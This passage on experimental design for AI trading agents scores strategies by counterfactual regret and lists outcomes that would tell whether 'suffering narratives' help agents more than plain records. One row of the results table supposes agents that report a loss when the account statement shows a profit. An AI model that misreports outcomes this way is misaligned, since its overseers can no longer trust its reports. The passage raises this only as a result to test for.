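The agents next consider 200 new trades, 100 with insider selling and 100 without, and half of each group is in biotech. On average, a full position loses $400 with insider selling and earns $300 without it. The table shows the expected result of four simple strategies and the counterfactual regret of each, which is how far it falls short of the best one.

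| Strategy | Expected result | Counterfactual regret |
|---|---|---|
| Enter every trade | −$10,000 | $40,000 |
| Take half a position every time | −$5,000 | $35,000 |
| Refuse every trade | $0 | $30,000 |
| Enter only trades without insider selling | $30,000 | $0 |

This scoring penalises both recklessness and paralysis. It also shows what an agent loses by always taking a reduced position, a policy that Mopgar's criterion for the moderate trade would have counted as correct.

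| Result | What it would mean for the suffering narratives |
|---|---|
| They earn more than the calm versions and the plain records | Evidence that the suffering language helps |
| They earn as much as the calm versions, and both earn more than the plain records | Evidence for the written lesson, but not for the suffering |
| They earn no more than the plain records | Evidence that the facts are enough |
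| They earn no more than neutral text | Evidence that the agent gains nothing from the content |
| After the unlucky loss, agents with these narratives avoid biotech more than agents with plain records do | Evidence that they carry bad luck into later decisions |
| They describe a loss when the account statement shows a profit | Evidence that they follow the message and not the outcome |

The experimenters should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as $3,000, which is a tenth of the best strategy's profit. They also need to test many different markets and losses. Mopgar's ten runs per condition could not have revealed a small advantage. If plain records led to the right decision in 90% of scenarios and suffering narratives in 95%, an experiment would need about 435 independent scenarios per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
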